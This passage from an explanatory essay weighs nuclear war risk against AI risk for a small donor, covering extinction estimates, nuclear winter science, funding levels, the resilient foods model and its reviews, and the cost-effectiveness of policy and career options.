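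That supports a low number, but critics doubted that any model could justify one this low. One of them asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion independent predictions on such subjects and expect to be wrong only once. The same critic said that a bank's model before the 2008 financial crisis might have put the chance of a disaster in mortgage securities at 10^-200, and a cautious banker who raised that to 10^-198 would still have been ruined. When a model produces a tiny probability, the chance that the model is wrong can be far larger than that probability.

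Grilo replied that an outcome can be very unlikely even when the subject is complicated. The human body is complicated, yet nobody will grow ten metres tall. Grilo had also used many models rather than one, and meant the one-in-a-million step to cover unknown dangers. If the superforecasters are right about extinction by 2050, the calculation misses 99.9998 percent of the risk.

The reply about height is weak, because billions of people have been measured but there has never been a large nuclear war. The critic also made the more precise point that if there is a 10 percent chance that the true yearly risk is at least 0.001 percent, the risk to use in a decision is at least 0.0001 percent, however small the other possibilities are. Grilo accepted this principle but still expected a tiny answer. However, the geometric mean fits badly with the principle. An ordinary average of Grilo's two inputs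 is 2.8 × 10^-10, which is 47 times the geometric mean, and a 10 percent chance of a much higher risk would add far more to that average than both inputs do.

Another critic objected to the comparison with mammals because a million years is how long a species typically lasts across all conditions, whereas the calculation should use humanity's chance of surviving a worldwide famine. If the chance of extinction is one in a million both in an ordinary year and after a nuclear war, the critic noted, then the war adds no risk. Grilo answered that people now produce far more food than they need, so humanity would be in the position of an ordinary mammal species only when food ran short. But ordinary species don't usually face a sudden loss of sunlight along with the ruins of a world war, and Grilo gave no evidence that the two situations are equally dangerous.

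Luke Oman, a co-author of a leading 2007 nuclear winter study, may offer a better number for this step. He guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Replacing one in a million with the higher of these raises the second input to 5.5 × 10^-8, or one in 18 million a year. That is more than 9,000 times Grilo's final estimate, and it leans towards overstating nuclear risk, since Oman had in mind nearly twice the soot that Grilo's threshold requires. Grilo's guess for AI is still 180 times higher. The critics give Ruth good reason to ignore the exact figure, but they do little to change how the two risks rank for direct extinction.

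### Harm that does not need extinction

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, agreed with Grilo that few nuclear wars could kill everyone and that Ord's estimate was too high. But he argued that direct extinction is the wrong thing to measure, because most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from what a war would do to the survivors' politics and technology.

Nuclear war could do lasting harm regardless of how cold a nuclear winter gets. Shulman's main example is a war between Russia and NATO that destroys most of both sides' economies and the supply chains for advanced computer chips. China would then dominate the world just as powerful AI arrived, and a single dictator might use that AI to make his rule permanent. An all-out war could also lead a state to release a hidden arsenal of biological weapons while wrecking everyone's defences against them. Even without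 either outcome, the war could end the international cooperation needed to deal with other dangers.

*A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks*, an essay from 2022, extends the argument to a single nuclear explosion in war. One use could lead to escalation, weaken the taboo on nuclear use that has held since 1945, or make states so distrustful that they race to build AI without proper safeguards. The essay argues that nobody can put odds on these outcomes, because there are almost no relevant historical cases, and recommends trying to prevent any use at all. That is sensible advice for someone who already works on nuclear risk, but it helps less with choosing between nuclear and AI work, because a danger with unknown odds could be larger or smaller than the alternative.

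Grilo doubted that the indirect harm was large, and would not have been surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-backed dictatorship this century were below one in 100 million. Grilo also found it suspicious that the projects best at preventing war deaths would also be the best at preventing dictatorship. Someone worried about dictatorship could work on preventing it directly, and most routes to it involve no nuclear war. Shulman replied that permanent rule through AI was not a remote possibility. Neither had much evidence. It is also uncertain whether a nuclear war would make such rule more or less likely, since it might slow AI development or frighten the survivors into more caution. Some researchers on catastrophic risks have guessed that the loss of long-term potential would be much larger than Grilo's estimates imply.

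Even so, Shulman has favoured giving nuclear projects unconnected with AI less than 1 percent of what he would put into additional AI work. This is consistent with his criticism of Grilo. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war that wrecks NATO and Russia has a 1 percent chance of happening in the next ten years, and would raise the chance of a permanent loss by five percentage points. The war then adds 0.05 percent to existential risk over the decade, more than eight million times what Grilo's estimate implies. But if AI carries a direct risk of 3 percent over the same decade, that risk is still 60 times larger. If an extra dollar also removes twice as large a share of AI risk as of nuclear risk, because fewer people work on AI risk, it does 120 times as much good when spent on AI.

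Shulman would still fund a few exceptional nuclear projects, since the best one available may beat an average AI project. He thinks any project that could substantially reduce the chance of war would also save present lives more cheaply than leading global health charities, but such projects are extremely scarce. His argument applies mainly to preventing war, and much less to protecting countries that stay out of it. If Ruth wanted to give to nuclear work for the sake of the far future, a group that tries to prevent crises would fit that aim better than one that plans emergency food for neutral countries. The emergency food could matter a great deal to people alive now, depending on how bad the famine would be.

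### How severe a nuclear winter would be

Scientists broadly agree that a very large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they don't agree on how much soot a nuclear war would put there. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere has no rain, so soot there can stay for years and spread around the world, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress. The severity of a nuclear winter therefore depends on how much of a city burns, how sooty the smoke is and how high it rises.

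Two groups have modelled the same war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues, mainly at universities, found that global temperature would fall by 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, found a fall of at most 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. When Grilo converted the two groups' results into soot per kiloton exploded, one figure was 68 times the other. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the estimates of fire and smoke that go into the climate models.

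Xia and colleagues, who include Robock and Toon, estimated the effects on the food supply. They found that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan fought with larger weapons than in the earlier comparison, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia. But how far the food goes also depends on how people use it. The table shows how much food would be available in the second year, according to the study's models, if countries shared it equally and people wasted none at home and ate the grain now fed to animals.

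| Soot in the stratosphere | Food per person per day | Compared with the 1,910 kilocalories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 47 million tonnes | 2,380 kilocalories | Enough |
| 84 million tonnes | 1,910 kilocalories (Grilo's interpolation) | Just enough |
| 150 million tonnes | 1,080 kilocalories | Little more than half |

If international trade in food stopped, about 10 million tonnes of soot would cause a shortage, even with the same measures against waste. In anything short of the worst war, many of the deaths would therefore come from failures of trade and sharing. The models also leave out switching to hardier crops and producing resilient foods, so the death tolls assume that the world adapts badly, as governments might well do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could raise food prices and bring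 down water and power systems far from any explosion, when governments would be least able to respond.

Real fires offer some evidence about how smoke from a nuclear war would behave, though none is a close match. In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and the astronomer Carl Sagan, an early proponent of nuclear winter, predicted that the smoke could disrupt Asia's monsoon. The smoke blocked most of the sunlight nearby but stayed below about 6,100 metres and soon washed out of the air (Andreyev 2026, *Fears Are Confirmed*, RIA Novosti). This failure, which sceptics often cite, counts more against Sagan's forecast than against the theory of nuclear winter, since scattered wells in a desert don't burn like a city on fire all at once.

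Hiroshima is a closer comparison. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes how researchers worked out the height of the smoke using the log of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. Its navigator wrote "Cloud gone" 97 minutes after the explosion. The smoke rose above 11.3 kilometres, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Enola Gay* (2026). That is nearly twice the height of the Kuwaiti smoke and makes it harder to argue that smoke from a burning city stays low. Over Japan in August, though, the stratosphere usually begins at around 15 kilometres or higher. Sunlight can warm dark smoke and lift it further, but the log does not show how much soot reached the stratosphere.

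Weather also affects how high the smoke rises. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, found with theory and simulations that heat from the fire alone is not enough to carry smoke into the stratosphere. The plume also needs the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, so the same fire could send smoke to different heights in dry and humid air. Smoke from the Japanese cities burned in 1945 should have cooled the world by 0.1 to 0.2°C. Temperature records are consistent with that cooling but too uncertain to confirm it.

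Recent research has also raised concern about ozone, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. Simulations summarised in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) suggest that 5 million tonnes of soot could destroy about 40 percent of the world's ozone, nearly double earlier estimates. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026) found that a small war in the tropics could do more damage to ozone than a large one elsewhere. Both results assume that the soot is already high in the atmosphere, so they raise the estimate of harm if smoke rises that far, but they don't show that it would.

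The National Academies study did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It found that some earlier studies had assumed states would fire their entire arsenals, when about half was more likely, and that fires and their smoke were among the least certain parts of the analysis. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists' positions tend to match their employers. University scientists usually find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy, play it down. But a group of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons funded one of the studies that found severe cooling, so funding is not a reliable guide to who is right.

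In an online discussion of the dispute, Michael Hinge argued that doubts about the models do not disprove nuclear winter and also weaken the Los Alamos case, since it relies heavily on modelling. He seems right, and the Hiroshima log slightly strengthens his point. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for an October 2026 lecture by Toon, says that blasts could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill perhaps ten times as many, though it calls the second figure hard to predict. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Until then, Ruth should treat a famine that kills billions after a large war as a serious possibility, but not the expected result of every nuclear war.

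### How much weight to give future people

The tournament's forecasts can show how the ranking depends on future people. Suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills two billion people, whether AI or nuclear weapons cause it. Let F be the number of people who would live later if humanity survived, and w the weight Ruth gives each of them compared with someone alive today, from 0 to 1. The expected loss from each risk is then:

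(chance of catastrophe without extinction × 2 billion) + chance of extinction × (8 billion + w × F)

| Value of all future people, in present lives (w × F) | Nuclear, superforecasters | AI, superforecasters | Nuclear, nuclear experts | AI, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 million | 65 million | 193 million | 420 million |
| 10 billion | 92 million | 103 million | 248 million | 720 million |
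| 100 billion | 158 million | 445 million | 743 million | 3.4 billion |
| 1 trillion | 824 million | 3.9 billion | 5.7 billion | 30 billion |

On the experts' forecasts, AI is the larger risk however much weight Ruth gives future people. On the superforecasters' forecasts, nuclear war is the larger risk if she gives them no weight, and AI becomes the larger risk once all future people together count for as much as 6.4 billion people alive today. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, she would only have to value each of them at 0.64 percent of a person alive today. She could also give the future little weight even if she thinks future people matter, for instance because she doubts that humanity will last long whatever anyone does now.

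Nuclear winter affects the comparison most when future people are given little weight. If a catastrophe of either kind short of extinction killed only one billion people, AI would rank slightly ahead on the superforecasters' figures even if future people counted for nothing. If nuclear catastrophes killed five billion and AI ones still killed two billion, AI would rank first only if future people together counted for more than about 45 billion present lives. This difference matters a lot to someone who cares mostly about people alive now, but a longtermist who counts trillions of future lives would rank AI first in either case.

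If only people alive today are counted, even Grilo's figures put the two risks close together. A yearly AI extinction risk of 0.001 percent means an expected 80,000 deaths a year. A similar calculation for nuclear war gives 0.00136 percent of the world's population, or about 110,000 deaths a year. Excluding future people therefore turns a gap of 1.7 million to one in favour of AI work into a small lead for nuclear work, though the AI figure leaves out every AI disaster short of extinction.

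## What an extra dollar or year of work buys

Expected deaths measure how large each danger is, but Ruth also needs to know how much of each danger her $3,000 would remove, given what others already spend. Private donors used to give far more to nuclear work than to AI safety (keeping AI systems from causing catastrophes), but in the past few years that order has reversed.

### Who pays for nuclear work

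Foundations gave $83.7 million to work on nuclear issues in 2018 and $27.2 million in 2021. These totals exclude government spending. They come from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants, as cited in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*.

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders of nuclear security work, announced that it was leaving the field. It gave over $30 million in final grants between 2020 and 2023, according to *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that its exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, after allowing for new funders, and argued that the field would still be badly short of money if that gap were filled. A few specialists suspected that MacArthur left because its grants had achieved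 too little. If they are right, the gap is partly a sign that other donors' grants might also achieve too little.

The remaining funders are small by the standards of AI safety. Carnegie Corporation of New York gave $8.2 million to 20 organisations in January 2026, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). The Ploughshares Fund, which works only on nuclear weapons, gave $3.8 million in 39 grants, according to Grantable's *Ploughshares Fund*, which uses a 2024 tax filing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, runs a fund that pays for research on reducing nuclear risk, advice to policymakers and work to strengthen organisations in the field, according to Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

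Several of these funders also award grants together. Their first joint round drew nearly 500 applications. The funders found more than $68 million in promising proposals and awarded $5.4 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. That is about 8 cents for every dollar requested in those proposals. The joint awards overlap with the funders' own totals. For example, Carnegie Corporation of New York lists a $680,000 award to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, that both it and Longview helped fund.

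Governments spend far more. One American agency was due to receive $2 billion in 2021 just to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, as Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) note in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. Much of such money pays for things no charity could do, such as securing nuclear material, but it is a poor substitute for independent groups that press a government to change its launch procedures. So whether to count it depends on which kind of nuclear work Ruth has in mind.

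### Who pays for AI safety

The best current list of AI safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from Manifund, a platform for small grants, which last updated it on 1 November 2026. Its figures add up to about $566 million from eight funders in 2025 and a projected total of about $1.85 billion from thirteen in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave $409 million in 2025 and plans to allocate $1 billion in 2026.

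The 2026 total partly reflects what funders intend to give. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and its public database showed only $287 million in relevant grants for the year so far, though the database omits at least two large grants worth more than $230 million together. Manifund estimates $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which has not published a list of its AI grants. Some money is also counted twice, when one funder gives through another, but the total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Half the expected total would still be 34 times what foundations gave to nuclear work in 2021.

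| Field and year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 2018 | $83.7 million | Foundation grants |
| Nuclear, 2021 | $27.2 million | Foundation grants |
| Nuclear, 2021 | $2 billion | One US agency's budget for stopping the spread of weapons |
| AI safety, 2025 | $566 million | Eight funders, with some double counting |
| AI safety, 2026 | $1.85 billion | Thirteen funders' expected giving, with some double counting |

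*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety workforce also grew, from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. About 600 of the 2025 total did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. A reader objected that the count missed dozens of organisations, and the author agreed to add those the reader had named, so the true number is probably higher. A comparable count for nuclear work would be hard to define, because diplomats, inspectors and military engineers do so much of it.

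Manifund estimates that the equivalent of only about 140 full-time staff handle the thirteen funders' AI safety grants, or $13 million per person in 2026. Staff with that much to give away can easily overlook a small project. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient argues that outside donors can often find grants two to five times as cost-effective as usual, partly because its main funder is badly placed to support some groups. But Coefficient is looking for partners who give more than $250,000 a year.

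Ruth's sum is large enough to matter. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,181 "rapid grants" for work on AI safety or biosecurity, averaging just under $3,000 each. Small AI projects also go without money despite the boom. In another funder's recent $1 million round, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but only 33 projects received grants.

### Logarithmic returns

A common way to model how marginal value falls as a field grows is to assume that each doubling of the money ever spent removes the same share of the problem. If S is the total spent so far and k is a constant, then:

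total progress = k × ln(S)

value of the next dollar = k ÷ S

Suppose one field has received $10 million and another $1 billion, and that each doubling of total spending removes 5 percent of a field's problem. The small field needs $10 million more to remove the next 5 percent, and the large one needs $1 billion more. The next dollar therefore removes 100 times as large a share of the problem in the small field as in the large one. The large field is still the better choice if its problem is more than 100 times as important.

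The same reasoning applies to people. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* objects to dividing a field's total achievement by its number of researchers, since 500 people would probably achieve much more than half of what 1,000 would. If so, the 1,001st researcher would add less than the average of the first 1,000.

Assuming logarithmic returns can mislead when spending is close to zero, because k ÷ S becomes absurdly large. It can also mislead because some projects achieve nothing until they are complete. For example, spending $4 million on testing a factory design is worth little if the full test costs $5 million.

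The funding figures could reverse an earlier result. In the example of a war that wrecks NATO and Russia, the AI risk was 60 times as large as the nuclear risk, and an extra dollar removed twice as large a share of the AI risk because fewer people worked on it. But AI safety now receives about 68 times as much from foundations and similar funders as nuclear work did in 2021. If total past spending differed by the same factor, and both problems responded equally to effort, an extra nuclear dollar would remove 68 times as large a share of its problem and come out slightly ahead. If Ruth also counts the $2 billion of government money, the two fields are about the same size and AI work again comes out far ahead. The answer depends on whether the government money pays for the same kind of work as her gift would.

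### The resilient foods model

Denkenberger and colleagues made the most detailed direct comparison of the two causes. They estimated how much a dollar spent on resilient foods or AI safety research would raise the expected value of humanity's long-term future. The money for resilient foods would pay for planning, research and trial production of foods such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from gas-eating bacteria.

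They built one submodel for food and one for AI, and filled in the food submodel twice. The first version uses a survey of researchers on catastrophic risks together with earlier published estimates. The second uses the judgments of one of the authors, Anders Sandberg. For a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, the food calculation is roughly:

yearly chance of war × years the preparation stays useful × share of humanity's potential lost in a war × share of that loss prevented ÷ cost

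With the average inputs from each version, this gives:

Survey: 0.6% × 20 × 42% × 30% ÷ $80 million = 1.9 × 10^-10 per dollar

Sandberg: 0.5% × 75 × 7% × 20% ÷ $40 million = 1.3 × 10^-10 per dollar

The results are close, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because the inputs differ so much. The surveyed researchers thought on average that a full-scale war would destroy 42 percent of humanity's long-term potential, six times Sandberg's 7 percent. But Sandberg expected the preparation to cost half as much and stay useful almost four times as long, which roughly cancels the difference.

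Denkenberger and colleagues also included smaller shocks that cut the world's harvest by about a tenth, such as extreme weather on several continents at once. In the survey version, preparing for these shocks helps the far future about as much as preparing for full-scale war, but in Sandberg's version it helps about a hundredth as much. So only part of a gift to resilient foods counts as nuclear work, and the size of that part depends on whether Ruth accepts the survey's estimates or Sandberg's.

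Denkenberger and colleagues made a deduction for moral hazard, the risk that a backup food supply would make states less afraid of nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal. Denkenberger's team estimated that such studies had raised the expected death toll from a nuclear war about tenfold, and that the arsenal cuts of the time had reduced the damage a war would do by perhaps 10 percent. This suggests that a food plan would lose about 1 percent of its value because states would keep larger arsenals. The survey version uses 4 percent, to allow for errors in this reasoning. Sandberg's version uses 0.4 percent, because the Soviet Union was also cutting its arsenal for lack of money.

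The AI submodel starts with a chance of roughly 5 percent that AI destroys humanity's potential. It assumes that 500 researchers will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent another 3 percent of the disasters. On average, each of the 500 added researchers prevents 3% ÷ 500 of the risk. With logarithmic returns, the first one added does about 1.4 times as well as that average. Each new researcher also brings others into the field, for a total of 2.3, and a career costs $6 million:

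5% × (3% ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ $6 million = 1.6 × 10^-12 per dollar

By this shortcut, a dollar spent on food does about 120 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety if we use the survey version's inputs, and about 80 times as much if we use Sandberg's. The full calculation, which drew the inputs from ranges 32,000 times, gave a smaller gap. The gap shrinks because dividing by uncertain quantities, such as the number of researchers in the field (90 to 1,000), changes the averages. The table compares food with AI safety after AI safety has already received $3 billion.

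| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 times as good, 98% confidence | 100 times, 99% |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 4 times, 93% |

Each confidence figure is the share of simulation runs in which food did better. The figures account for uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about its structure. Denkenberger and colleagues say the uncertainty about structure is very large and significantly lowers their overall confidence.

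### How well the model holds up

Three of the four authors had ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that would gain if donors accepted their conclusion. They sent the survey to 32 researchers and received eight replies. Two of the replies were the authors' own, and four came from people who said they were affiliated with ALLFED. The paper says this could bias the answers towards food. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the 42 percent is hardly an outside opinion.

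The Unjournal, a project that pays experts to evaluate research in public, commissioned three reviews of the paper, which it calls largely positive. The reviewers rated the paper 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness specialist, gave the lowest rating, praising the paper's ambition but thinking it "premature to reallocate funding from AI Risk reduction to resilient food" on this evidence alone.

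Bates's most basic complaint was that the paper compares food with AI safety when it should compare each with doing nothing, because a mediocre food programme would look excellent beside a very bad AI programme. He also argued that if resilient foods could undercut ordinary food when prices rose, companies would have a reason to develop them without charitable funding. This second objection is strongest for the smaller shocks, because a company can't count on working markets in which to recover its costs after a full-scale nuclear war.

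He also doubted the assumption of logarithmic returns, because money spent on inventing a food yields nothing until the invention is complete. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023), Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the programme consists of many separate steps, and that cheap early research raises the chance of success. That seems right for planning and laboratory work, but less so for building a pilot factory.

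The cost estimate is more open to challenge. Bates thought it absurd on its face that about $86 million could prevent some 40 percent of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, especially as the model seems to assume that transport and supply chains keep working. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that the estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. The 100-millionth dollar has only a four- to sixfold lead, which a tenfold increase in cost would eliminate. The lead for the next dollar spent in 2022 could withstand such an increase, but ALLFED has spent more money since then.

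The other two reviewers, the probability expert Anca Hanea and the political scientist Scott Janzwood, were less critical, though Hanea pointed out that the paper never tests whether a differently built model would give the same result. Janzwood, who disclosed that Sandberg was a friend and former colleague, worried that a policymaker might mistake "84% confidence" for a measured frequency. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs before choosing his own. They added that they wanted more money for food but did not intend it to come from AI safety.

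The paper's AI inputs are now out of date. It put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year, less than one percent of what Manifund expects for 2026. The field had passed 500 people by 2025, and Manifund's database now lists $3.5 billion in AI safety grants, which is past the $3 billion point. With logarithmic returns, the next AI dollar is worth 3 ÷ 3.5, or 86 percent, of what it was at $3 billion. Another $1.85 billion would reduce that to 56 percent.

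Faster progress in AI favours AI work because it makes the danger more urgent. It also shortens the time in which food preparations could be useful, because advanced AI might destroy humanity or produce much better ways to survive a famine. If that time is ten years, the survey version's estimate falls by half and Sandberg's falls by 87 percent.

In an online discussion in 2026, Denkenberger wrote that AI timelines had become much shorter, but that AI safety would also receive far more than $3 billion. He added that the yearly risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, although that risk might matter for fewer years. On balance, he thought the comparison had not changed much. Several of these changes do affect the comparison in opposite directions, but he gave no new calculation to show that they cancel out.

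*Speedrun demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food* is an outside assessment of pilot projects for resilient foods, which Marie Buhl, then a junior researcher, did in a few days. She estimated very roughly that $260 million would lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or $2.6 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, with a 70 percent range of $22,000 to $27 million. Denkenberger and colleagues' median for the first $100 million works out at about $5,000 for the same reduction, roughly one five-hundredth of Buhl's figure. Both estimates are uncertain, but Buhl had less reason to favour resilient foods.

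### What $500 million might do for nuclear policy

Resilient foods would help after a war. The best source on the value of preventing one is the 2024 survey of nuclear experts and superforecasters, which also asked about policies. The most popular policy was a crisis communications network, a secure system that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk even after physical damage or a cyberattack.

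Williams and colleagues asked how likely states were to adopt the network, and how likely they would be if someone spent $500 million on promoting it. The median expert's estimate rose from 15 to 25 percent. The median expert also thought that the network would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, which they put at 5 percent, by a quarter. If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, the expected number of deaths averted is:

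10% (rise in the chance of adoption) × 25% (cut in risk) × 5% (risk) × 10 million = 12,500

That is $40,000 per death averted. The median superforecaster thought the money would raise the chance of adoption from 10 to 18 percent, the network would cut the risk by 15 percent, and the risk was only 1 percent. On those estimates, the money would avert 1,200 expected deaths, at about $417,000 each.

The second most popular policy was for every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems for ways a weapon could be used by accident or mistake. Experts thought that $500 million would raise the chance of adoption from 15 to 30 percent, and that the reviews would cut the risk by 20 percent. That comes to about $33,000 per death averted, slightly less than for the network. Superforecasters thought the same money would raise the chance of adoption only from 7 to 10 percent, and that the reviews would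 cut the risk by 10 percent, which comes to about $1.7 million per death averted. The two groups therefore disagree about which of the two policies is more cost-effective.

Multiplying medians like this can give a very misleading result. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1, 5 and 30 percent, and think a policy would cut it by 5, 25 and 50 percent respectively. The medians are 5 and 25 percent, and multiplying them gives a reduction of 1.25 percentage points. But multiplying each expert's own two answers and averaging the results gives 5.4 points, because the most worried expert also expects the policy to work best. If the most worried expert expected a 5 percent cut and the least worried a 50 percent cut, the medians would stay the same but the average would be 1.1 points. A better calculation would start from each participant's own answers.

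The survey also asked how likely a catastrophe would be if states adopted the policy, not how much the policy itself would reduce the risk. Nuclear powers that all agree to share a communications network are probably on better terms already, and some of the expected fall in risk may be due to that. $500 million is also more than 18 times what foundations gave the whole field in 2021. Ruth's gift would be about one part in 167,000 of that sum, and she would have to assume that every dollar reduces the risk by the same amount.

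The largest uncertainty may be how many people would die. The survey defines a catastrophe as at least ten million deaths. If the average catastrophe killed 100 million people, the network would cost $4,000 per death averted using the experts' figures and about $42,000 using the superforecasters'. If it caused a nuclear winter that killed two billion, those costs would fall to about $200 and $2,100. The dispute over soot therefore matters as much to the value of nuclear work as the dispute over how likely a war is.

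### What AI safety work might achieve

No survey links a sum of money to a named AI safety policy in this way. The most usable recent estimate is from Impact List, a website launched in 2026 that ranks wealthy philanthropists by the good their donations do. Its estimate for AI safety work is $137 per life saved over the next 100 years, or about $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. On its default assumptions, AI safety is the most cost-effective of its causes, according to *Introducing Impact List*.

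At that price, Ruth's $3,000 would save 22 lives in expectation and lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2.5 in a billion. The one-in-a-billion figure in her table was invented, but it is in the same range.

The number is less trustworthy than its precision suggests. The site's creator used language models for most of the research behind it and did some manual review. The creator admits in *Introducing Impact List* to having no reputation as a researcher, and also says that users can't see the prompts behind the estimates. The site doesn't distinguish the effect of the average dollar from that of the next one, which is a serious gap when funding may have tripled in a year. It also doesn't account for the possibility that one gift replaces another.

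Better methods would reduce some of these problems, but someone would still have to guess how much a group's successes lower the risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates randomised trials as impossible for this kind of work, since nobody can compare many worlds that received a grant with many that did not. It recommends measuring intermediate results instead. Ruth could ask, for example, whether a group's tests had led a company to fix a model, or whether legislators had used its proposals. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that doubling all AI safety work would prevent between 0.1 and 10 percent of the disasters, a hundredfold spread in a single input. Some safety research may even do harm, if companies use it to build more powerful systems sooner.

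The estimates for the far future can at least be put on one scale.

| Work | Source | Cost of lowering existential risk by one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, first $100 million | Denkenberger and colleagues, median | About $5,000 |
| Resilient foods, pilot projects | Buhl | $2.6 million |
| AI safety, at $3 billion already spent | Denkenberger and colleagues, median | $2.5 million |
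| AI safety | Impact List | $1.2 million |

Three of the four estimates are within about a factor of two of each other, and the outlier was made by people working on the cause it favours. Without it, resilient foods and AI safety look about equally good for the far future, though the margins of error are far larger than the gap between them. Comparing lives saved this century gives a similar result. According to a comment on *Introducing Impact List*, an estimate by the research group CEARCH implies about $170 per life for policy work like ALLFED's, against Impact List's $137 for AI safety. But CEARCH found volcanoes a much larger threat to sunlight than nuclear war, so most of that benefit may have little to do with nuclear weapons.

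Preventing war looks weaker by comparison, at $40,000 or more per death averted if a catastrophe kills 10 million people. It becomes competitive only if a war would kill far more people than that, or if Ruth can find a project that costs far less than a $500 million campaign. She could look among the proposals that the joint funders have not funded.

### A year of work

Ruth could also change careers. With Denkenberger and colleagues' inputs and a field of 1,100 people, one more researcher lowers AI risk over a whole career by:

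5% × (3% ÷ 1,100) × 1.4 = 1.9 in a million

Over the 27 years until Ruth turns 65, that is about 70 in a billion a year, or 28 times the effect of her $3,000 gift at Impact List's price. But Ruth is an accountant, and an organisation that didn't hire her would probably hire someone else. If that person would have done the job nine-tenths as well, her own contribution is a tenth of the total, or 7 in a billion a year, which is still nearly three times the effect of her gift.

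AI safety has more money than its funders can easily spend, and some of them now pay people to join the field. Coefficient is looking for founders to start new organisations. BlueDot has given 95 people or projects an average of about $59,000 to help with career changes into AI safety or biosecurity. The Astralis Foundation, another AI safety funder, expects to hire in operations, which is closer to Ruth's skills than research is. Nuclear organisations seem to have plenty of promising projects but very little money, so a new employee may take a salary that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

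Volunteering carries less risk than a new career. Five hours a week is about 250 hours a year. If a small organisation would otherwise pay a bookkeeper $40 an hour, Ruth could save it about $10,000 a year by doing the books in the evenings, more than three times her $3,000 gift. This would help a nuclear group as much as an AI one.

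## How the two risks affect each other

Powerful AI could end the nuclear danger or make it worse, and a nuclear war would change who builds AI and how carefully they do it. Work on one risk can therefore affect the other, which Ruth's calculations so far leave out.

### How many years count

Nuclear war is a state risk, meaning that its cumulative probability grows for as long as the arsenals exist. AI takeover is closer to a transition risk, which humanity faces once, and waiting reduces it only if people use the time to prepare.

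*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies this distinction to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower the chance by about one percentage point. Meanwhile, humanity would still face state risks such as nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and asteroids. By Ord's estimates, these risks total about 0.003 percent a year, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much existential risk as it added.

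The one-point figure is a guess, but delay would still be favoured even if it were far too high. A better reason not to wait for centuries is that other new technologies bring transition risks too. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers add up to about 8 percent this century, nearly as much as his 10 percent for AI. A well-behaved superintelligence might help people avoid these other dangers.

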